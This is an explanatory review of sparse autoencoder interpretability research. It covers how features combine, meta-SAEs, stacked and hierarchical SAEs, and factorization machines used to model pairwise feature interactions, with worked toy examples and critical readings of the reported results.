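# Units that combine sparse autoencoder features, and how to trace them to a model's neurons

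## Features, neurons and three meanings of "combination"

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the numbers represent and which parts of the model produce them. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a list of the model's numbers as a sum of a few pieces. Many of these pieces correspond to something a person can name, such as stars, coffee or legal citations.

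An ordinary SAE adds features together, which may be too simple. The name "Starbucks" has to do with stars and coffee, but so does a sentence about drinking coffee under the stars, and a plain sum has trouble telling the two apart. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) give this example in *PolySAE*. They trained an SAE with added product terms and found a term that pairs star with coffee on the company's name. Other researchers have put a second set of learned units on top of an ordinary SAE, also to capture what features do together. It is harder to tell whether such a unit matches anything in the model itself, partly because "combination" has three different meanings in this literature.

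### The residual stream and its neurons

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a starting vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output, so the running vector, known as the residual stream, is at every depth the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts:

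$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j \le \ell} \left(\text{attn}_j + \text{mlp}_j\right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a crowded communication channel. Each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and about 100 more per dimension have yet to read from it.

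A neuron is one unit inside the MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes the result through a non-linear function $\sigma$, and scales a fixed output vector by what comes out:

$$a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

Here $r_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_i$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the vector the neuron writes. The neuron's activation is $a_i$, the number after the non-linearity. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, defines activation the same way. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Many newer models instead use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the stream. A single gated neuron can therefore combine features by multiplying a reading of "star" by a reading of "coffee".

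Neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present.

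*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one property. The inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first property is present, at strength 1, then reading the plane along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. All three values are then correct, even though the plane has only two dimensions. If two properties are present at strength 1, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the result is identical to having no properties present. The reading for one property can therefore depend on another merely because they share space, which is a possible explanation to consider for any reported joint effect.

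This form of superposition goes with the linear representation hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) restate the hypothesis as two conditions: properties combine by addition, and a stronger property means a longer vector in the same direction. The hypothesis concerns only the step from properties to activations. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models* that the properties themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text. A model may need a complicated computation to work out "this is the coffee company" and still represent the result as a single direction.

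### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to recover those directions from the activations alone. Its units go by the same name as the properties they are supposed to match, features, although the match is a hope and has to be tested. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

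$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{\text{dec}}\, z = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature and far more entries than $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared length of the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Older SAEs use a ReLU in place of TopK and get their sparsity from a penalty on the sum of the activations, which also shrinks every activation towards zero.

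Researchers train SAEs on different parts of a model. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the 512 neurons of an MLP, so each decoder direction is a list of 512 neuron weights. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream. A direction there isn't a list of neuron weights, so researchers have to trace it back to neurons through the layers that wrote to the stream.

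Suppose a toy SAE has four features in three dimensions. "Star" has direction (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has direction (0, 1, 0), and the other two have directions (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, $b$ is zero, and the SAE keeps the top $k = 2$ features. If the token "Starbucks" produces the activation (2, 1, 0.5), the four encoder readings are 2, 1, −0.8 and −0.2. The SAE therefore keeps star and coffee, and the reconstruction is 2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0).

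| Token | Activation | Star | Coffee | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a star, no coffee | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) | none |
| coffee, no star | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | none |
| "Starbucks" | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

Star adds (2, 0, 0) in both the first and third rows. The decoder is a weighted sum in which only the weight $z_i$ varies from token to token, and the direction $d_i$ is fixed whatever else is active. Other features can affect the weight, since with TopK a few stronger ones may push star out of the top $k$, but they cannot change the direction. No choice of activations for star and coffee will therefore produce the 0.5 in the third coordinate.

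### Three claims about "star" and "coffee"

People say that star and coffee "combine" into Starbucks, and they may be making any of three claims.

In the first meaning, the activation itself contains a part that appears only when both features fire. In the toy example, this part is the leftover (0, 0, 0.5). A decoder with a product term could produce it, since 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the term is zero whenever either feature is inactive.

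This claim depends on the dictionary. If the SAE had a fifth feature that pointed along (2, 1, 0.5) and fired alone on the company's name, the error would disappear, along with any sign of a combination. Koromilas and colleagues think standard SAEs remove the error this way, and they consider it a bad solution because the new feature hides how the company's name relates to stars or coffee. But the model may in fact have a separate Starbucks property that the dictionary was too small to include. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic reported that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model it came from had information about individual coffee shops there. An error on tokens where two features both fire is therefore weak evidence of a joint part until someone has ruled out a missing feature.

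The second claim is about what happens next: later layers respond to the two features jointly. Take the activation to be a perfect sum, with no leftover, and let a neuron in a later layer compute ReLU(star + coffee − 2). With both features present it gives 1. With star alone it gives 0, with coffee alone 0, and with neither 0. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. If $g$ stands for the measured response, it is

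$$I = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{star}) - g(\text{coffee}) + g(\text{neither})$$

which here equals 1. Change the neuron's constant from −2 to 0 and the four responses become 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that $I = 0$. The neuron still has its ReLU, but on these four inputs it behaves like a straight line. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove the general version: if everything downstream is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the activations under test, feature effects add up exactly. Their experiments remove chosen features' contributions and hold everything else fixed, including the reconstruction error. A leftover like the one in the toy stays in place through every condition, so the measurement concerns the later layers.

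Such interactions are not rare, even though the residual stream is additive. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* describes what happens when an experimenter adds a vector to the stream at some layer. At later layers, the stream is still a sum of layer outputs, but each later layer's output may have changed, because the MLPs, normalisation steps and attention all respond non-linearly. We should therefore expect some interaction almost everywhere, and the useful question is how large it is.

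The third claim is that neurons in the model computed the Starbucks property from star and coffee. For example, earlier layers might write "star" to the residual stream based on the word's spelling, and attention might bring "coffee" over from an espresso mentioned earlier in the sentence. A few MLP neurons might then fire only when both are present and write a new direction for the company. This example is hypothetical, but there is good evidence for closely related mechanisms.

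*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes to look for neurons in the Pythia family of models that respond to a two-word compound but not to either word without the other. It found many for each of 21 compounds. For "social security", three neurons in one early layer each fire on the pair and mostly don't fire when only one of the words is present. Each also fires on a lot of unrelated text, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. This is a joint computation at the level of neurons, with words rather than SAE features as the inputs.

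*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tests combination causally. Busigin and Pinter split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and checked whether the model rebuilt the whole word's representation at the second piece. Then they copied the output of one component from a run that succeeded into a run that failed. When the two words shared their second piece ("po-or", "err-or"), copying the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they shared the first piece, copying the attention output closed 1%, and copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention delivers a signal about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. Because the experiment copies the output of the whole MLP, it shows which layer combines the pieces but not which neurons do.

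The three claims are not always true together in practice. If neurons compute the Starbucks property and write it in its own direction, an SAE trained above them can give it its own feature and reconstruct the activation as an ordinary sum. The computation is then joint, but the activation has no joint part. The ReLU neuron in the toy example also responds jointly to an activation with no joint part. An activation may also have a joint part that nothing later in the model reads. A unit that reduces reconstruction error is therefore evidence for the first claim only, and each of the other two needs its own experiment.

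### Two tasks

This subject involves two tasks. The first is to learn combination units, which are second-layer units whose values depend on two or more features together, and to check that they capture an interaction rather than just which features tend to fire on the same token. The second is to trace such a unit to the features it depends on, and then to the neurons behind those features. Researchers have made progress on each task, mostly separately, but no published study appears to have traced a learned non-linear unit all the way to neurons.

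Neurons are hard to interpret, but they are worth studying mainly because they are parts of the model, so deleting one changes what the model computes. A dictionary is an approximation fitted afterwards, and even a very large one loses a lot. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Experimenters can avoid this damage by adding the error back, writing the stream as reconstruction plus $e$, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with SAEs for a Gemma model. The model then runs as before, but part of the stream is an error vector that isn't broken down into features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A combination unit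 is one step further removed from the model, since it is fitted to the output of a dictionary that is itself fitted.

Tracing behaviours to neurons would be of little use if every behaviour involved most of them. Recent work is encouraging. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) concludes what its title states, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that a small fraction of the neurons in one Llama layer accounts for most of that layer's role in adding numbers.

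## A second sparse autoencoder on top of the first

A second SAE can be trained on either the first SAE's dictionary, which holds one fixed direction per feature, or its feature activations, which differ for every token. Training on the directions produces a meta-SAE, which finds features that point in related ways, while training on the activations finds features that fire in related ways. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design "cascaded" and the second "stacked". Only the stacked design can respond to two features being active on the same token, although the best-known results come from meta-SAEs.

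### Training on decoder directions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, started from an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on the residual stream of the small language model GPT-2 Small. They treated its decoder directions as a data set of 49,152 vectors. Their meta-SAE rebuilds each vector from a new dictionary of 2,304 directions, one for each of its own units, the meta-features. If $u_m$ is the direction of meta-feature $m$ and $c_{im}$ is its strength in feature $i$, then

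$$d_i \approx b' + \sum_m c_{im}\, u_m$$

where $b'$ is a constant vector. On average about 4 of the 2,304 strengths are non-zero for any one feature. The rebuilt directions account for 55.47% of the variance of the originals.

The standard example is a feature that fires on mentions of Einstein. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post, lists its meta-features with their strengths: scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20) and words starting with a capital E (0.19). According to the post, a mention of Einstein always involves such properties, so the sparsest description is a single feature whose direction already includes them.

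Sparsity can produce such features even when the properties are independent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn one feature for each of the nine colour-shape pairs and use only one for a blue square, which scores better on the training objective because fewer features are active. A meta-SAE can then split that feature back into blue and square.

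To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to match descriptions of a feature's meta-features to the correct feature out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options were random features, so fairly rough descriptions would have been enough to identify the correct one.

The meta-features are also similar to the features a small SAE learns directly from the model's activations. When Bart and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the nearest direction from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They point out that anyone who already has a small SAE may therefore not need a meta-SAE.

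### Why a meta-SAE cannot find an interaction

Putting the decomposition into the first SAE's decoder shows what a meta-feature does on a given token. Leaving out the constants,

$$\hat{x} \approx \sum_i z_i \sum_m c_{im}\, u_m = \sum_m \Big(\sum_i c_{im}\, z_i\Big) u_m$$

The bracket on the right is the value of meta-feature $m$ on the token, a weighted sum of feature activations with fixed weights. Star adds the same amount to this sum with or without coffee, so the interaction $I$ is exactly zero. The meta-SAE's non-linear step doesn't change this, because it acts on the directions, once per feature, before any token comes in.

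The meta-SAE's training data also contain no record of which features fire together. As one reply under the post puts it, there are "no tokens involved". If star and coffee always fired together in one collection of text and never did in another, the same dictionary would still produce the same meta-SAE. Co-occurrence affects the meta-SAE only indirectly, by shaping the first dictionary, as with Einstein and German.

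Suppose the SAE in the previous section's toy example had a dedicated Starbucks feature with direction (2, 1, 0.5). A meta-SAE with the star and coffee directions would rebuild it as 2·star + 1·coffee and leave (0, 0, 0.5) as error, even though that remainder is the joint part a combination unit should capture. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Some of that could be joint parts like this one, though limiting each feature to about four directions would probably leave a large error anyway.

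Meta-features may still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. Bart and colleagues tried to edit what GPT-2 Small predicts about Tokyo. Replacing the Tokyo feature with the Paris feature changed the country to France, the language to French, the continent to Europe and the currency to the euro. They then rebuilt the direction without three of Tokyo's meta-features and with one from Paris, for words typical of Romance languages. Now the model gave French and the euro but kept Japan and Asia. The edit was not very clean, since Japan went from being over 300 times as likely as France to less than 3 times. They also searched through every combination of the two cities' meta-features, and one that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-feature for the letters "-us", so some of the successes may be luck.

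### Training both SAEs together

If a meta-SAE can detect features that are blends of others, researchers can also use it to discourage them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two SAEs side by side and penalises the first for every direction that the second rebuilds easily. The penalty for feature $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's version of the direction. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared error of 1 gives 0.37. The first SAE minimises its usual loss plus $\lambda_2$ times the average penalty.

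Training alternates between the two SAEs. For ten steps the first SAE trains on the model's activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each direction away from its current reconstruction. For the next five steps the meta-SAE trains on the new directions. Levinson used GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features in the first SAE and 1,800 in the second, and compared the first SAE with an identical one trained alone.

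The main measure was co-occurrence, calculated as the phi coefficient. This is the correlation between two on/off signals, and it is zero when two features fire together as often as chance predicts. The best of nine settings ($\lambda_2 = 0.3$, $\sigma^2 = 1$) lowered the average size of phi by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. But Levinson also reports four other SAEs trained alone, which averaged 0.00215, and against that baseline the reduction is only about 2%. The strongest penalty ($\lambda_2 = 1$) raised co-occurrence by 2.6% to 3.8%.

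Levinson also used a language model to score how interpretable the features were. Given a description of a feature, the model has to distinguish a real example of text that activates the feature from an altered one. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The average was 0.230 for the SAE trained alone and 0.248 for the jointly trained one. The difference is small, and when Levinson paired the features of the two SAEs, the jointly trained one scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. Individual cases are more striking. For example, the SAE trained alone had one feature for the word "too", while the jointly trained one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too".

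The penalty makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Squared error went up by 9.3%. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

The results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, are weaker. Levinson compared settings on SAEs that had not finished training, and co-occurrence changed only slightly, with both increases and decreases. The setting that did best on GPT-2 Large was the only one with a clear gain, improving the interpretability score by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 features.

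Zhao and colleagues also train the two SAEs together, but they do the reverse and reward the first SAE for directions that the second can easily rebuild. They work with models that take images as well as text, and they want the second SAE to group related features, such as "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle". They measure success by how similar the features in each group are, judged by the images that activate them. On one model and data set, this score fell from 0.78 to 0.63 when they stopped the two SAEs from influencing each other's training.

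One method makes the dictionary harder to decompose and the other makes it easier, and the reported features are better in both cases, by each method's own measures. How decomposable a dictionary is therefore depends partly on the training objective, so we should be careful about treating it as a property of the model. In both methods the second SAE still works only on directions, so the argument about interactions applies here too.

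### Training on activations

A second SAE trained on activations receives the whole list $z$ for each token. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of features, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. This is enough to build a soft AND, a unit that fires only when two features are both present. If star and coffee are always either 0 or 1, then

$$y = \text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1.5)$$

gives 0.5 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, so this is a real combination unit.

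Real feature activations vary in strength, however, and then the same unit makes both kinds of mistake:

| Star | Coffee | Output | Both present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | yes |

A strong star with no coffee gives the same output as a true pair, and a weak pair gives nothing.

Whatever its weights and threshold, a single threshold unit either misses some pairs or fires on some features that appear alone. Suppose each feature can reach a strength of $M$, and the unit is $\text{ReLU}(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 - \theta)$. For the unit to output zero whenever only one feature is present, both $w_1 M \le \theta$ and $w_2 M \le \theta$ must hold. Averaging the two gives $(w_1 + w_2)M/2 \le \theta$, so the unit also outputs zero when both features are present at half strength.

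The second layer could avoid this by receiving only whether each feature is on or off, but that discards how strongly each one is active. It could also multiply the two activations, or compute the smaller of the two as $\min(z_1, z_2) = z_1 - \text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$. Because activations are never negative, the minimum is zero whenever either feature is absent, but computing it this way requires a subtraction after the ReLU, which an ordinary SAE unit does not have.

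The training objective is a further problem because it does not require units to compute an AND. A stacked SAE has to reconstruct the activations, and the easiest way to do that is to learn which features fire together. Suppose star and coffee always fire together at equal strength. A unit that computes their average, $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, can reconstruct both perfectly. It gives 1 with both at 1, and would give 0.5 with only one at 1 and 0 with neither, so its interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. Someone looking only at the text that activates this unit would see star and coffee together every time and could easily mistake the unit for a combination unit.

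Features that often fire together may not indicate a new concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 120 pairs of SAE features that fire together at least five times as often as chance. Some of the overlaps were new concepts, but for most pairs the overlap was the most typical part of both features. Six overlaps had no describable pattern, even in cases where the features fired together 18 times as often as chance.

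Zhao and colleagues argue that stacking can fail even at rebuilding the activations. Their theorem covers a second SAE that is smaller than the first and has fewer active units, such as 2 instead of 6. If the first SAE is large enough, no such second SAE can accurately rebuild every possible set of activations, provided its decoder does not magnify small differences too much. The intuition is that there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 6 active features out of 1,000, but only 124,750 ways to choose 2 units out of 500.

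This does not rule out stacked SAEs in general, because real text produces only a small part of those possible sets, and the theorem does not apply to a second layer with as many active units as the first. Zhao and colleagues also found that a stacked SAE scored badly, at 0.33 compared with 0.78 for their own method. But that score is higher for groups of similar features. Star and coffee are not similar, so a unit that correctly detected the pair would score poorly.

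Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the second SAE yet another input, taken from a factorization machine, which models pairs of features by multiplication.

### Features that can fire only if their parent does

Hierarchical SAEs avoid the threshold problem by using an on/off gate. In the version of Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, every top-level feature has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that feature is active:

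$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j\, x) \Big)$$

Here $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, $S_j$ is the small SAE, and $U_j$ maps its output back to full size. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 lower features and uses one at a time. The idea is that the model represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, a "marriage" feature has lower features for divorce and engagement.

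A lower feature's output depends on both its own reading of the activation and whether its parent is on. When the parent is off, the output is zero however strong the reading is, so a single strong input can't activate the feature the way it could activate the threshold unit. In this sense, a hierarchical SAE does learn combinations.

They are a restricted kind, though, because each lower feature has one parent and combines it with a fresh reading of the activation instead of a second feature from the dictionary. A "coffee" unit under "star" would have no link to the ordinary coffee feature. More importantly, the design is meant for cases where one concept implies the other, unlike star and coffee. Every corgi is a dog, so "corgi and dog" means "corgi", and a perfect corgi detector would not need the gate.

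Muchane and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level features. We would expect the extra lower features alone to reduce the error, so this is not strong evidence for the gate. They also report less feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. This benefit doesn't require a gate. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also reduced absorption with a decoder that is still a plain sum. They trained nested dictionaries of increasing size and required each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

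Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, put the gate inside a single dictionary by multiplying each lower feature's activation by 1 if its parent is active and by 0 if not. They also show that a feature isn't necessarily another's child just because it fires only when the other does. In one of their SAEs, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and most of the interpretable, less frequent features counted as its children by this criterion. In another, a feature for times and dates had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", always when the parent was only weakly active.

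Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction that best predicts when the child fires, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with it. The political feature fails this test. Their SAE, trained on GPT-2 Small, produced many more passing pairs than the alternatives, although some of its pairs still fail and unusually many of its features never fire. Its gate allows a child to fire only when its parent does, so the fact that they fire together isn't evidence that they belong together.

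## Fitting a factorization machine to what the autoencoder misses

Multiplying two feature activations avoids both of the threshold unit's mistakes. A star activation of 2 with no coffee gives 0, and two weak activations of 0.7 each give 0.49. The obstacle is the number of pairs, since a dictionary of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$, or about 1.25 billion for 50,000 features.

Rebuilding an activation takes a vector of weights for each pair of features, rather than the one weight per pair that would be enough to predict a single number. OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, has 3,200 dimensions in its residual stream, so each pair would need 3,200 weights. All the pairs together would need 4 trillion, more than a thousand times as many weights as the model has. Many pairs also rarely or never fire together in the training text, which leaves little or no data for learning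 their weights.

### Multiplying pairs without listing them

Recommender systems have the same problem. A shop may want to predict how a particular customer will respond to a particular product, but most customers have never bought most products. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, solved this by giving each feature $i$ a short list of numbers $v_i$, also called an embedding, and calculating the weight of each pair from the two lists:

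$$y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, z_i z_j$$

With 300 numbers per feature, 50,000 features need 15 million numbers instead of 1.25 billion weights.

The pair weights are no longer independent. Suppose star has the embedding (1, 0), coffee (1, 1) and tea (1, 0.8). Star and coffee then get a weight of 1, and so do star and tea, even if no text mentions star and tea together. This lets a factorization machine handle pairs it has never seen, which helps when tea behaves like coffee but is misleading when only star and coffee have a special meaning together. At most 300 non-zero vectors in 300 dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another, so unless most of the embeddings are zero, many pairs will get some weight whether or not the features interact.

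He and Chua (2017), in *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics*, kept the products as a vector instead of adding them up to one number. If $a_i = z_i v_i$ is a feature's embedding scaled by its activation, their pooled vector is

$$p = \sum_{i<j} a_i \odot a_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A small neural network then processes $p$. With one hidden layer, this beat a plain factorization machine by 7.3% on two recommendation tasks.

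Nobody has to go through the pairs one by one to compute $p$. In any single coordinate, multiplying out the square of the sum gives each value times itself once, and each pair twice:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j$$

Rearranging this gives the sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i a_i^2\Big]$$

For two features with values 3 and 1, the right-hand side is (16 − 10)/2 = 3, which equals 3 × 1. 250 active features form 31,125 pairs, but the calculation needs only the 250 values and their squares.

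Claflin used a neural factorization machine to look for interactions between SAE features. Both the preprint and the published paper put the identity's bracket in a different place, so the ½ applies only to the first term. For the values 3 and 1, this gives 8 − 10 = −2.

| Active values | Correct identity | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 alone | 0 | −4.5 |
| 1 alone | 0 | −0.5 |

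This may just be a typo. If the code computes the printed version, the interaction is still right, since −2 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 3. But the pair term would also respond to single features, by subtracting half of each one's square, so some of its improvement to the reconstruction could come from features acting alone.

### Predicting the autoencoder's error

Claflin proposes that a network uses the same activations to store which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". An ordinary SAE would capture which concepts are present but leave at least part of the information about how they combine in its reconstruction error.

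To test this, Claflin took activations from layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, running on Wikipedia text, and trained an SAE with 50,000 features. A factorization machine then learned to predict the SAE's error from its feature activations:

$$\hat{e} = Wz + b' + N(p)$$

The first two terms are the linear part. The last term is the non-linear part, in which a small network $N$ turns the pooled vector of 300 numbers into a correction to the activation. Training used 5 million tokens.

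The prediction lowered the reconstruction error on held-out text by 23.4%, from 0.3672 to 0.2811. The reduction on the training text was almost the same, at 23.2%, so the factorization machine had not just memorised its training data.

The last step added a second SAE, which reads a vector inside $N$, after its first layer and before its ReLU. It expands the vector's 300 numbers to 7,500 units. Each of the 300 numbers is a weighted sum of products of feature activations, plus a constant. If only one feature is active, there are no products, so (with the correct identity) a unit's input doesn't depend on how strongly that feature is active. These are therefore combination units by construction, unlike the units of a stacked SAE, which may only record which features fire together. But each unit reads a sum over all the active pairs, so it isn't necessarily specific to any one pair.

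### How much of the correction comes from products

The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction, with an average size of 0.2773 against 0.0130 for the non-linear part. If the reduction in error splits the same way, the products in the non-linear part removed only about 1% of the original error.

The linear part cannot contain any interaction between features. Adding it to the SAE's reconstruction gives

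$$\hat{x} + Wz + b' = (b + b') + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i + w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$. This is an ordinary SAE decoder in which each direction $d_i$ has moved to $d_i + w_i$.

Any improvement from a second decoder is surprising. For given feature activations, the decoder with the smallest squared error is the solution to a standard least-squares problem. If the first decoder is already that solution, a second decoder using the same activations cannot lower the error on the training data. So a linear gain of more than 20% suggests that the first decoder was a poor fit for the activations it was tested on, or that the linear part had access to more features.

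The likely reason is that Claflin restricted the SAE to its 250 strongest features per token for this comparison. Claflin also reports an SAE error of 0.136, with 86.4% of the variance explained, apparently before the restriction. If the errors are on the same scale, the restricted SAE combined with the factorization machine still had twice the error of the unrestricted SAE alone.

Suppose the restriction removes a weak "café" feature from a token but keeps the strong "coffee" feature. If café usually accompanies coffee, a second decoder can lower the error by adding a bit of the café direction whenever coffee fires. It has then learned which features occur together, but nothing about how they combine. Lowering the error would be even easier if the factorization machine received all the features instead of only the 250, because its linear part could put the missing ones back. The paper doesn't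 state which set the machine received.

Other work suggests that we should expect a linear function to predict SAE error well. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Claflin's predictor used the SAE's features instead of the activation, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a large, linearly predictable error is common in SAEs and is not in itself a sign of missing interactions.

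Claflin partly accepts this, describing the correction as a mixture of combinations that a much larger SAE could learn and patterns that no linear decoder could capture. Even the second group may contain missing features, since a pair term for star and coffee could stand in for a single Starbucks feature that the dictionary lacks. Claflin acknowledges this possibility too, and suggests studying how these terms develop during training to see if they become ordinary features.

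One of the controls could have helped show whether the products are needed. Claflin trained another SAE directly on the error vectors, with no factorization machine, and reports that it showed "no added significant reconstruction loss" compared with the factorization machine. This could mean that the extra SAE brought no significant improvement, which would support using products, or that it did about as well as the factorization machine, which would suggest that the products were unnecessary. The paper gives no figure for this control.

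### Training the parts together

In a later version, Claflin trained the SAE and the factorization machine together from the start, with 1,024 active features per token. The reconstruction is the sum of the SAE's output, the linear part and the non-linear part, and training minimises its squared error. The error was 0.162, 41% lower than the 0.275 for an SAE alone.

Claflin also tested how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. The test comes from *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), in which Gurnee measured the change in a model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Gurnee found that SAE errors disturbed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the baseline, random errors of the same size. Claflin's ratio was 2.99 for the SAE alone and 2.1 with the factorization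 machine added afterwards. The paper also reports how much each part achieves by itself:

| Improvement over the SAE alone | Linear part only | Non-linear part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, trained in sequence | 29.8% | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| KL divergence, trained together | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Prediction loss, trained together | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

The non-linear part contributes more when all the parts are trained together, but most of its contribution overlaps with the linear part's. Once the linear part is in place, adding the products improves KL divergence by 1 percentage point and prediction loss by half a point. The abstract gives a much higher figure for the non-linear part, 16.5% with 3% of the parameters. This appears to be the table's 8.6% divided by its 51.9%, so it ignores the overlap. A sentence added to the published paper after the preprint acknowledges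 the overlap and suggests that most of the computation may be low-order.

The KL results also partly depend on the reconstruction results. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length. A 23% reduction in squared error would therefore by itself lower KL divergence by about 23%, unless the random errors used for comparison shrank by the same amount.

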